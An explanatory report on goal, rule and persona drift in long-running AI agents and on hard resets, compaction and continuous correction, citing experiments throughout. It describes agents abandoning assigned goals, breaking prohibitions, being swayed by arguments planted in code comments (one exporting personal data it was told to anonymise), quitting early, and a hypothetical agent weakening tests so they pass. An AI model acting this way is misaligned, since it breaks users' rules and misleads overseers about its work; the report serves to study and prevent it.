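# Hard resets and continuous correction for keeping long-running AI agents on specification

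## What is a long-running agent, and which parts of it can be reset or corrected?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser, in a loop to carry out a task. A long-running agent runs this loop for hours or days with little human input. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's strongest technical model can work on loosely defined engineering tasks for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, which are agents that each handle part of the job. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a team of agents that spent a little under two weeks writing a computer-checked proof and produced about six billion tokens (word fragments).

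Over a run of that length, an agent can stop doing what people asked of it. An agent's specification is the goal, rules and character that a developer or user has told it to keep to, and drift is a gradual departure from that specification during a run. Developers can respond in two broad ways. A hard reset discards the agent's working record and starts again from a fixed point. Continuous correction keeps the record and steers the agent back towards its specification while it works.

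A hypothetical coding agent has a twelve-hour job with the goal of moving an online shop's code from an old database library to a new one and getting the tests passing. It also has three rules: never touch the payments folder, ask before deleting anything, and do not use the internet. The user typed the goal and the rules into the first message, then left the agent to work.

### The agent loop

The harness is the program around the model. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, its coding agent, a harness supplies file access, a way to run commands, permission checks, memory loading, and the loop that chains actions together. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text.

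*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a list that starts with the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the definitions of the available tools, followed by notes on permissions and the working folder, and then the user's message. It sends the list to the model, which replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the call and its result to the list, and sends the whole list again. The turn ends when the model replies with a message and no further call. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

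The text that the model receives at each step is its context. Codex keeps its requests stateless, meaning the server keeps no record of the conversation between requests, so the harness has to resend it each time. At hour six, the agent can therefore use information from hour one only if the harness still includes it in the context or the agent can look it up in files.

Because each request resends the history, the total number of tokens sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds k tokens, the nth request carries about nk tokens, and the first n requests together carry about kn(n+1)/2. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model, used an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a software-repair benchmark. If that total includes every resend, the average request held about 52,000 tokens.

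A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that it can handle in one call. The open models in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) have windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of one million. Once the conversation exceeds the window, the request fails. *How Compaction Works in Pi* (Earendil, 2026), which explains the coding agent Pi, gives two options at that point, opening an empty conversation or making a smaller version of the existing one.

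Harnesses usually act before the history reaches the context limit. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the trigger as ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history, L is the context limit and α is the fraction of that limit at which the harness acts. The paper's main tests use 100,000-token histories and a 128,000-token window, so α is about 0.8.

### Where the agent's state lives

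Suppose the coding agent has a context window of one million tokens and has not yet had to shorten its history. At hour six, its state is stored in seven places.

| Place | What it holds at hour six | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training fixed, unchanged since the start | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
| System prompt | General instructions for coding work | The whole run, since the harness sends it with every request |
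| Running context | 640,000 tokens of messages, tool calls and results | Until the harness clears, trims or summarises it |
| Activations | The model's internal numbers for the tokens it is processing | One pass through the model |
| Cache | Stored keys and values for earlier tokens | Until the provider drops it; usable only while the text before it stays the same |
| Persistent memory | A file with three notes | Across contexts, until someone edits or deletes it |
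| Changed files | 60 rewritten modules and two deletions | Until someone reverts them |

The running context begins with the user's opening message, whose goal and rules take up about 60 tokens. The rest is the text of some 90 source files, the output of 45 test runs (mostly failures, several of which trace back to the payments folder), the agent's plan and reasoning, and two exchanges in which the agent asked to delete an old database file and the user agreed. The specification now makes up about one in ten thousand tokens of the context. The fixed material at the start is also small. The worked example in Anthropic's *Explore the context window* allots 4,200 tokens to the system prompt and 680 to the agent's saved notes, out of a window of 200,000.

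The memory file holds the command that runs the tests, a list of finished modules, and a note that the user is fine with deleting old database files. The last note is wrong because the user approved only two particular deletions, and the rule about asking first still applies.

As a model processes a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, or vector, called the token's activation at that layer. From the activations the model derives two more vectors per token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to draw on earlier ones. Providers store these keys and values in a cache to avoid computing them again at every step. A token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so the provider can reuse them only when a new request opens with exactly the same text. Earendil points out that after Pi summarises old history, even the recent messages it kept word for word must be computed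 again, because they now follow a different opening. Emptying only the cache adds time and expense but should leave behaviour unchanged, since the same text produces the same keys and values. It may change behaviour if the model filled the cache while someone was altering its activations.

Persistent memory is loaded back into the context when a new session starts. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that a new Claude Code session starts without the old conversation, but the harness loads CLAUDE.md, a file of the user's standing instructions, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes (whichever comes first) of notes that the model saved earlier. A bad note can therefore affect later sessions. A bad edit can too, because the agent will read it the next time it opens the file. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before changing it, which the user can restore, but it has no such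 undo for actions on remote databases or live deployments.

### Three kinds of drift, and ordinary loss of competence

Goal drift is drift in which the agent comes to pursue a different objective from the one it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, give the example of a coding agent that at first respects limits on which files it may change and later strays into forbidden directories. By the definitions here that example breaks a rule and may leave the goal intact. Their experiment is a cleaner case: a simulated fund manager has instructions to pursue either profit or low emissions, and the two call for different stocks. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reuse the simulation and score drift at each step as

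GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, M the money in stocks that fit the rival goal, and T the total budget. A fully invested fund scores 0 if it holds only the right stocks and 1 if it holds only the wrong ones. The score looks at present holdings, so an agent that strays and then corrects itself can return to zero.

Few real jobs have such a clear measure. In the coding example, an agent whose goal has drifted might treat passing tests as its whole objective and start to weaken the tests that fail. Each change could look reasonable by itself. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift is hard to catch during a run because it builds up from steps that are locally plausible.

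A side constraint is a standing rule about how the work is done. Under Wang and colleagues' test, a rule is a side constraint if removing it changes the range of acceptable behaviour but not the task. All three of the coding agent's rules pass this test. An agent that loses a side constraint can still pursue the right goal efficiently, which makes the loss easy to miss. The loss can be sudden if the harness drops the sentence that contained the rule, and restoring the sentence fixes this. In other cases the sentence is still in the context but no longer affects what the agent does, and repeating it may do little.

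Persona drift is when a model slips out of the helpful assistant character it normally has after training and into harmful or bizarre behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked this in three open models, using a direction in the activations that separates the default assistant from other characters the model can play. The models stayed in their default character during coding and other bounded tasks, but drifted from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or when pressed to reflect on their own processes. The coding agent is probably at low risk of persona drift, though the study looked at conversations with fairly small models, not twelve-hour jobs.

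An agent can also get worse at its work while still pursuing the right task. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation and found them less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. In the web-search experiments of Xia and colleagues, newer models gave up or offered answers they had marked as uncertain long before the context window was full. Asking them to keep searching barely helped. For one model, GLM-4.7, the share of runs on the BrowseComp benchmark that ended this way fell from 58.2% to 57.8%.

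The length of the text may not be the only cause, since the chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and every step depends on the one before, it completes H steps with probability r^H, so an agent that is 99% reliable per step finishes a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the two causes with synthetic tasks, shortening the context while holding the number of steps fixed. As tasks got longer, success fell faster with the shortened context than with the full one. This is weak evidence about today's agents, because the models were mostly old or small and the shortened context also removed some of the agent's earlier working, but it is a reason not to assume that shortening the context improves performance.

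Drift is not always easy to distinguish from incompetence. Menon and colleagues counted it as drift when some of the trading agents they tested identified the right goal but then failed to sell the stocks that conflicted with it. Some of the coding agent's failures are easier to classify. A misspelt function name is a mistake, while an edit inside the payments folder breaks a rule even if the code is good.

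### What each remedy touches

In a hard reset, the harness discards the running context and opens a new conversation with the system prompt and a fixed starting message. It may also include a handoff, which is a set of files or notes that carry over the state of the work. For the coding agent, a hard reset would restore the goal and the three rules word for word and remove six hours of failed tests from the context. The 60 rewritten modules would stay, and so would the memory file with its false note about deletions. Removing that note requires a memory wipe, which clears persistent memory but does not by itself change the current conversation. Undoing the edits requires a third operation, on the files. None of these operations changes the weights, so a tendency that comes from training will remain.

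Truncation also acts on the running context but removes only the oldest or bulkiest parts, without summarising them. Anthropic's guide for developers describes a mild form that clears old tool results the agent can fetch again but keeps the record that each call was made. A harness that cuts the oldest messages first is more dangerous for the coding agent, whose rules are in the first message.

Compaction is a partial reset that replaces older history with a summary, usually written by the model, and then continues the run. Pi, for example, keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens unchanged and summarises everything older. Drift can survive in both the summary and the recent messages. Compaction may also drop parts of the specification. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md.

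Continuous correction adds a reminder of the goal or rules to the running context and leaves all the earlier text in place. A person can type the correction mid-run, or the harness can insert it automatically. The correction can also come from another model. For example, *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* trains a supervising agent to detect goal drift and intervene before the work is finished.

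Steering instead changes the model's activations while it generates output. Someone with access to the model's internals adds a steering vector, a direction that strengthens or weakens some behaviour. Lu and colleagues did this at a middle layer for every token. They also used a more selective form, activation capping, which changes an activation only when its component along the chosen direction leaves a set range. Neither method changes the text in the context, so if the coding agent's rule about deletions has dropped out of that text, pushing the model towards its usual assistant character will not restore the rule.

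## What pulls an agent away from its specification?

An agent can drift because of its running context, such as its own earlier mistakes, or because of something outside that context, such as a habit from training or a misleading comment in a file. The difference matters because clearing the context will not fix a misleading file. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave an agent a clear goal or rule, changed one thing about its surroundings, and counted how often it strayed.

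### Copying earlier behaviour

Arike and colleagues first used the fund-manager simulation in 2025, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In each simulated quarter, the agent receives a budget and chooses stocks. It also receives news articles and stakeholder emails that contain arguments for the rival goal but no instruction to switch to it. The original drift score compares each run with a baseline run without this pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

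When the system prompt gave only the goal of maximising profit, the models ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding a few sentences of instructions to pursue profit alone and ignore emissions removed almost all of the drift.

Drift came back in a harder version of the task, where the agent had to pursue profit temporarily before switching to its main goal of cutting emissions. Most models drifted more the longer the first phase lasted, and they were worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with a drift score of zero for its purchases in all 240 runs.

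By the time of the switch, the agent had a long record of buying the wrong kind of stock, and its instructions were tens of thousands of tokens back. Arike and colleagues tried to find out which of these mattered. First they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone explained little. Then they kept the user's messages but swapped the agent's replies for random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and the models that drifted most in the original task tended to drift most here too. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive. The drift score is also hard to interpret here, because a model that copies random strings cannot trade and so scores high without favouring the rival goal.

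*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gives cleaner evidence from a simpler task. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records in a row and numbered each one. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval altered one of the model's past replies to make the count ten too high, the model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. It had been counting by reading the last number and adding one, so it had no way to notice that the last number was false. The experiment tested a count rather than a goal, but a plan or a list of finished modules could go wrong in the same way.

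### Inheriting another agent's drift

By early 2026, newer models could largely withstand the original pressure test. Menon and colleagues reran it with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without extended reasoning. They used ten random seeds per experiment and the 0-to-1 score based on current holdings. Over 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations.

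The researchers then gave the other models the 30-step transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, as if it were their own, and had them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3 and the standard Gemini model, which had shown no drift before, moved further towards the wrong stocks. In one run Qwen3 praised a holding for supporting the fund's commitment to sustainability, despite an instruction in its system prompt to ignore emissions completely. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently stuck to the goal.

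This is better evidence for copying than the random strings, because the transcript contains realistic behaviour and the system prompt still states the correct goal. However, the new model also inherited GPT-4o-mini's portfolio, so it began with a poor score and had to sell stocks to improve it. No condition passes on the portfolio without the transcript, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. Still, the inherited portfolio cannot explain why some models bought more of the wrong stocks.

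The effect also depends on the setting. In a second simulation, the agent orders an emergency-room queue. It is instructed to put insured patients first but receives messages urging it to go by medical need. Drift is measured as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. Among the models that took over from a drifted GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3 retained notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than managing a portfolio. They used only five seeds, so the result is preliminary.

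They also repeated the goal-switching test with emissions as the temporary goal and profit as the main one. The newer models recognised when to switch, and most then had low drift, except Qwen3 and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models instead took over from GPT-4o-mini after a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. The others mostly spent new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks. In one transcript, Qwen3 named two stocks as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. A partly vague specification may have contributed to such failures, since GPT-5-mini struggled in the earlier takeover test until the system prompt stated that the budget included money already invested.

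The goal-reversal test most closely resembles correcting an agent's instructions while keeping its history. Each model traded for profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change in the conversation, and ran the model for ten more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". Correcting the system prompt therefore doesn't always override a long history of contrary behaviour.

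Menon and colleagues tried a short test for identifying models at risk of drift, but its results only partly matched the models' behavior in other tests. They set profit as the goal in the system prompt and immediately followed it with a user message asking for low emissions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 obeyed the system prompt in every run, which fits their resistance to drift. Qwen3 obeyed it the next most often, though it drifted in several of the long tests, and the Gemini models mostly followed the user, though they switched goals reliably in the reversal test. The short test measures whose instruction a model obeys when the system prompt and user conflict, but a drifting agent may have seen no conflicting instructions, only its own past actions.

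### Losing force as the context grows

Instructions can also weaken when the agent has made no mistakes to copy and the harness has deleted nothing. A common explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. The model gives each token a score s, and token i receives the share

e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

The attention shares add up to one, so every new token takes some attention from the earlier ones. In the coding example, the goal and rules take up 60 of 640,000 tokens. If all the scores were equal, they would receive about 0.01% of the attention. To receive half of it, they would need scores about 9.3 higher than those of the other tokens, because e^9.3 is roughly 640,000 divided by 60. A model can learn to score them that much higher, so a long context tends to dilute attention to the goal and rules but doesn't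 always do so.

Some direct evidence indicates that attention matters. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports that models followed an instruction better when their attention to it was boosted by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the text's length, but they also began to echo the instruction. In multi-turn conversations, a constant boost of the same average size worked just as well.

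In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) concludes that agents increasingly break "do not" rules as a conversation goes on but keep following "always do" rules. In 4,416 trials with 12 models, an agent debugging a simulated web application read a policy file at turn 2. The file contained eight formatting rules, three of which required something (such as including an incident number) and five of which banned something (such as bullet points). Between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a long incident report, and a script checked it against the rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials when the request came at turn 5, but in only a third at turn 16 and a fifth at turn 25. It followed each of the three requirements at least 93% of the time throughout.

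The detailed results support a narrower claim. Gamage has rule-by-rule data over time for only four models. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but its compliance with the other three bans never fell below 87%. Qwen 3.5 stopped following the bullet-point rule too, but from the start it was also bad at following one of the requirements, to end each reply with a fixed tag. Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in 178 trials with the basic set of tools. Among the models without rule-by-rule data, Claude Sonnet 4 broke at least one rule in 16% of trials at turn 5 and 27% at turn 25, while GPT-4.1's rate fell from 10% to 3%.

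The model may copy its own earlier replies, which could explain part of the decay that did occur. A required phrase appears in every reply, so the model can copy it from the last one, but a reply that obeys a ban on bullet points gives it nothing to copy. Once the model writes a bulleted list, it has an example of the wrong behaviour. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate this effect from loss of attention. The hypothetical coding agent's "do not" rules, such as staying out of the payments folder, may also behave differently from formatting rules, which Gamage chose because training does not reinforce them.

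The kind of text that fills the context may matter as well as the amount. Across Gamage's trials, failures rose with the number of tokens, not turns. But when Gamage compared descriptions of cloud-computing tools with neutral filler of similar length in two models, the filler accounted for 38% of the extra failures in one and none in the other. In Serval's counting task, a block of irrelevant text before each record made the model miscount in all 20 runs, even though the context was never close to full.

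An agent can break a rule that it still remembers. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and followed it with ordinary questions that invited longer answers. At each checkpoint they made two copies of the conversation, then asked the model to restate the rule in one and gave it the next task in the other. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could state the rule but did not follow it. If this carries over to agents, asking the coding agent to recite its rules at hour six would be a poor way to check that it still obeys them.

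Zhu and Yuan also found that models don't always break rules more often as a conversation gets longer. On average, models both completed the task and kept the rule 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 62.4% and lost ten points over that span, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 100% throughout. Many of the failures appeared early, so they were ordinary failures to follow instructions rather than drift. However, twelve turns is very short compared with a twelve-hour job.

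### When the specification arrives in pieces

In all these experiments the agent has a complete specification near the start, but real users often add requirements as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split 600 complete instructions into fragments and revealed them one at a time to 15 models, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Putting all the fragments into a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the wording of the fragments was not the main problem.

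Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts, measured at the 90th percentile, got 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early, and then build on that answer even when later messages contradicted it. This is another case of an agent relying on its own earlier output, and it appeared in conversations as short as two turns.

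Newer models have the same problem, though some largely avoid it on coding tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the tasks and tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the task came in one message and 55.4% when it came in several. But on coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed at 99%. Some of the largest losses were on database tasks, where Claude Sonnet 5 scored 42% and the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 38%. Similar scores from such different models suggest that part of the gap may come from how the test splits or scores these tasks.

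A second comparison avoids this difficulty because every version splits the task the same way. Adding two clarifying questions that changed nothing lowered average accuracy from 55.4% to 51.0%. When the user instead proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy fell to 47.4%, and the wrong answers often included the rejected proposal. A user who tells the coding agent "maybe we should drop the old tables" and then "no, leave them" could therefore make the deletion more likely than if they had never mentioned it.

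Other recent tests had similar results but add less evidence. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the multi-turn loss in systems that look up documents before answering, although at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, for undesirable habits such as flattery. All 15 models that it tested in both settings were more likely to fail at least one check in a conversation than on an opening message, partly because each check on a conversation covers several replies and so gives the model more chances to fail.

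Accuracy can also fall within a single run. In Mittal's synthetic tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after going wrong. This pattern is consistent with agents building on their own mistakes, though the tasks measure competence rather than obedience.

### Pressure from training and from files

Some causes of drift do not depend on a long transcript, though a long transcript can make them worse. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. The harness copied the rule from a file into the system prompt, so it was present at every step. In some runs, comments in the code contained arguments against the rule.

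One rule required the agent to save time by using a stored login check instead of confirming the user's identity again. When code comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke this rule more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also readily broke rules when the comments cited privacy. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes responded to pressure by exporting personal data that it was required to anonymise.

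This lopsidedness suggests that values from training influence which instructions an agent abandons. Arike and colleagues also noticed while designing their emails that appeals to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm worked best. But the comments on the two sides may not have been equally persuasive, and a careful engineer might refuse to follow some of the rules, such as one that required writing passwords into the source code. An agent that breaks such a rule may be showing good judgement, but it has still departed from its specification, and anyone who can add a comment to the code could use the same method to influence it.

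### Which causes return after clearing the context

Clearing the running context removes the transcript and leaves everything else in place.

| Where the cause sits | Examples | What happens after clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Running context | Earlier wrong actions, premature answers, rejected proposals, large amounts of old text | It goes, unless a handoff repeats it |
| System prompt | A vague or incomplete goal | It returns with the first request |
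| Weights | Values from training, a strong tendency to copy | It stays |
| Persistent memory | A false or outdated note | It returns when the harness loads the notes |
| Files and other outside state | Comments that argue against a rule, bad edits, the wrong stocks | It returns when the agent reads or uses them |
| Incoming messages | Emails or requests that push towards another goal | It returns with the next message |

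The case for clearing an agent's context is strongest when the agent has copied its drift from its own record. Qwen3 stayed close to its goal when it began with an empty history but departed from it after reading GPT-4o-mini's. However, clearing the context would not have reversed GPT-4o-mini's stock purchases. Similarly, if the coding agent has already weakened some of the tests, they would remain weakened after a reset. The agent would no longer see why it had changed them and might take them for the project's normal standard.

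Clearing the context can also remove the specification itself. Gamage's agent learned its rules by reading a file at turn 2, so the rules were part of the transcript, and clearing it would delete them along with the text that was crowding them out. A harness that clears the context has to reload such rules, and one that summarises it has to make sure the summary keeps them.

Several causes can act together. When GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 continued the same drifted transcript, only Qwen3 drifted, so the outcome depended on the model as well as the text. Clearing the transcript removes the bad examples but not the model's tendency to copy them, so the agent may drift again after a new mistake. In Saebo and colleagues' experiment, the comments would still be in the code after a reset, and GPT-5 mini would still have the values that made them persuasive. Persona drift can also return if the conversation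 that triggered it continues.

Persistent memory is the least studied of these places, since none of the experiments above let an agent carry notes from one context to another. It could matter, though. The coding agent's false note about deletions, for example, would reach a fresh context without the two exchanges that prove it wrong.

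## What does clearing the context restore, and what does it cost?

A hard reset removes everything in the running context, including material the agent might copy and information it might still need. A full reset of the coding agent at hour six would go as follows.

1. The harness stops the run at a point where no edit is half finished. It saves the files in version control, which records each set of changes so that someone can inspect or undo it.
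2. The agent writes a handoff that lists the finished modules, the failing tests, the approaches it has ruled out and the next task.
3. The harness opens an empty context with the system prompt and the user's original message.
4. The new session reads the handoff.
5. It compares the handoff with the real state of the work by running the tests and reading the recorded changes.
6. It starts on the next task.

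The third step restores the specification word for word and also makes it a larger share of the model's context. If the system prompt, the message and the handoff total 6,000 tokens, the 60 tokens of goal and rules make up 1% of the context instead of 0.01%.

The fifth step is there because the agent that writes the handoff may have drifted. If the agent weakened three tests to make them pass, its handoff will probably list the modules they cover as finished, and running the tests will seem to confirm this. The change would be found only if the new session compared the tests with their versions from before the job.

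### Clearing part of the context

The simplest partial method is a sliding window, in which the harness drops the oldest messages as new ones arrive. This is poorly suited to correcting drift because it keeps the most recent messages, where a gradually drifting agent has strayed furthest. It also drops the user's opening rules unless the harness exempts them.

Clearing old tool results is safer, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes it as one of the lightest ways to shorten a history. According to He's *Context engineering* (2026), Anthropic's version starts by default when the context reaches 100,000 tokens and keeps the results of the last three tool calls.

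Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with summarising in *The Complexity Trap*. They ran three versions of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The first version kept the full history. The second masked old tool outputs by replacing each one with a short placeholder once it was more than ten turns old, but the agent could still see all its earlier reasoning and actions. In the third, a model summarised 21 turns at a time and left the last ten untouched. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

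| Model | Full history | Masking | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

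Both methods cut costs by roughly half in most cases, and summarising had no consistent advantage to justify its extra complexity. The only statistically significant changes in success were the two drops in the last row, where success fell more than twice as much with summarising as with masking.

Masking saves so much because tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. If the same share applied to the hypothetical coding agent, masking would cut its 640,000-token history to a little over 100,000 tokens plus the most recent outputs. The history would still grow, but more slowly, whereas repeated summaries keep it within a limit. Lindenbauer and colleagues combined the two methods on 50 tasks, masking first and summarising only as a last resort. This cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

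Summarising also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. They did not test this explanation directly, and with Qwen3-32B, masking lengthened the runs instead.

These experiments measured solved tasks and cost, not drift. Masking is probably a weak remedy for drift because it leaves the record of decisions in place, and agents in the trading experiments drifted further after reading a record of bad decisions. Masking does remove the test logs and file listings around those decisions. Removing them could help if the amount of text is weakening an instruction, or if a file the agent read contained an argument against its rules.

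A larger comparison suggests that partial clearing helps mainly by keeping the agent from running out of context space. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested four models with no context management and with four combinations of clearing and summarising. All the versions kept the system prompt and the task description word for word. Managing the context raised success on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 percentage points with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. The share of unmanaged runs that failed by overflowing the window was 78.7% at the smaller size and 8.7% at the larger.

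Fan and colleagues also labelled what the agents were doing at each turn and found that managed runs went through much the same phases as unmanaged ones but lasted longer. If old text had been badly distorting the agents' work, removing it should have helped even when the window was large enough. But 128,000 tokens is only a fifth of the coding agent's history at hour six, so the result may not hold for much longer runs.

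### Session caps and restart loops

A developer can also reset on a schedule, without checking whether the model has drifted. Microsoft did this with its Bing chatbot in February 2023. Early users had published long conversations in which the chatbot threatened them or declared its love, and Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke replies in a tone it had not intended. It limited sessions to five turns, each with one question and one answer. The user then had to start a new topic with an empty context. A few days later Microsoft raised the limit to six turns.

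The Bing cap was a hard reset that carried nothing over to the next conversation. It limited how far the chatbot could slip out of character in one conversation, but it also ended conversations that were going well. A person searching the web can retype a question, but a coding agent that lost its history every five turns would make little progress unless something else preserved the state of its work.

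Restart loops use files for that purpose. In the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, which Geoffrey Huntley introduced in July 2025, a script repeatedly feeds the same prompt to a coding agent. In the talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic engineers Prabaker and Wilson (2026) explain that the useful version first divides the work into features, then gives each one a fresh session. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* describes a similar loop. In each pass, the agent completes one task, saves the code if the checks pass, marks the task as done and records what it learned before the loop resets the context.

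Anthropic's Ralph Wiggum plugin for Claude Code keeps the agent in one session, with compaction, and sends it back to work when it tries to stop early. The plugin's name can be misleading because it does not reset the context. An agent in its loop can carry its earlier behaviour from one pass to the next.

Both loops need a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of passes or a check that the work is complete, and a badly chosen check can encourage drift. If the coding agent's loop ends as soon as all tests pass, the quickest way to end it is to weaken the tests. Clearing the context doesn't remove this incentive, because each new session runs under the same rule.

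### Anthropic's harnesses

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of using resets over long runs. Its first design appeared in *Effective harnesses for long running agents* in November 2025. According to Prabaker and Wilson, an initialising agent turns the user's request into a list of features, each with steps for testing it and a flag that shows whether it passes. The agent also creates a progress file, a version-control repository and a script that starts the application.

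Every later session begins with an empty context. The agent reads the progress file, starts the application and runs a quick test. It then chooses one feature that does not yet pass, builds it and tests it in a browser. If the feature works, the agent saves the code and changes its flag to passing, and the harness opens another session for the next feature.

This design addresses a problem that resets can create. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's post, describes one failure in which later sessions saw a lot of working code and wrongly declared the whole project finished. An agent with no memory of the plan has little reason to doubt that conclusion unless it sees a list with many features still marked as failing. The team stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it than an ordinary text document,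 though the format doesn't prevent them from doing so.

A second report, Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), explains why the company had considered resets essential. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not fix this. Anthropic attributes the difference between compaction and resets to the clean slate that a reset provides.

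Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, observed the same habit. According to *The model that learned to worry*, Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, giving precise but wrong numbers, and took shortcuts as a result. Cognition's fix involved turning on a version of the model with a million-token window. This suggests that the model's estimate of its remaining space triggered the shortcuts, not the content of its history. A fresh context and a larger window would both raise that estimate.

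The habit largely disappeared when Anthropic moved to Claude Opus 4.5. The company removed the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session, with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) says the resets had become "dead weight". Prabaker and Wilson said in their talk that the change came one model later, with Opus 4.6, but both of Anthropic's written accounts name Opus 4.5.

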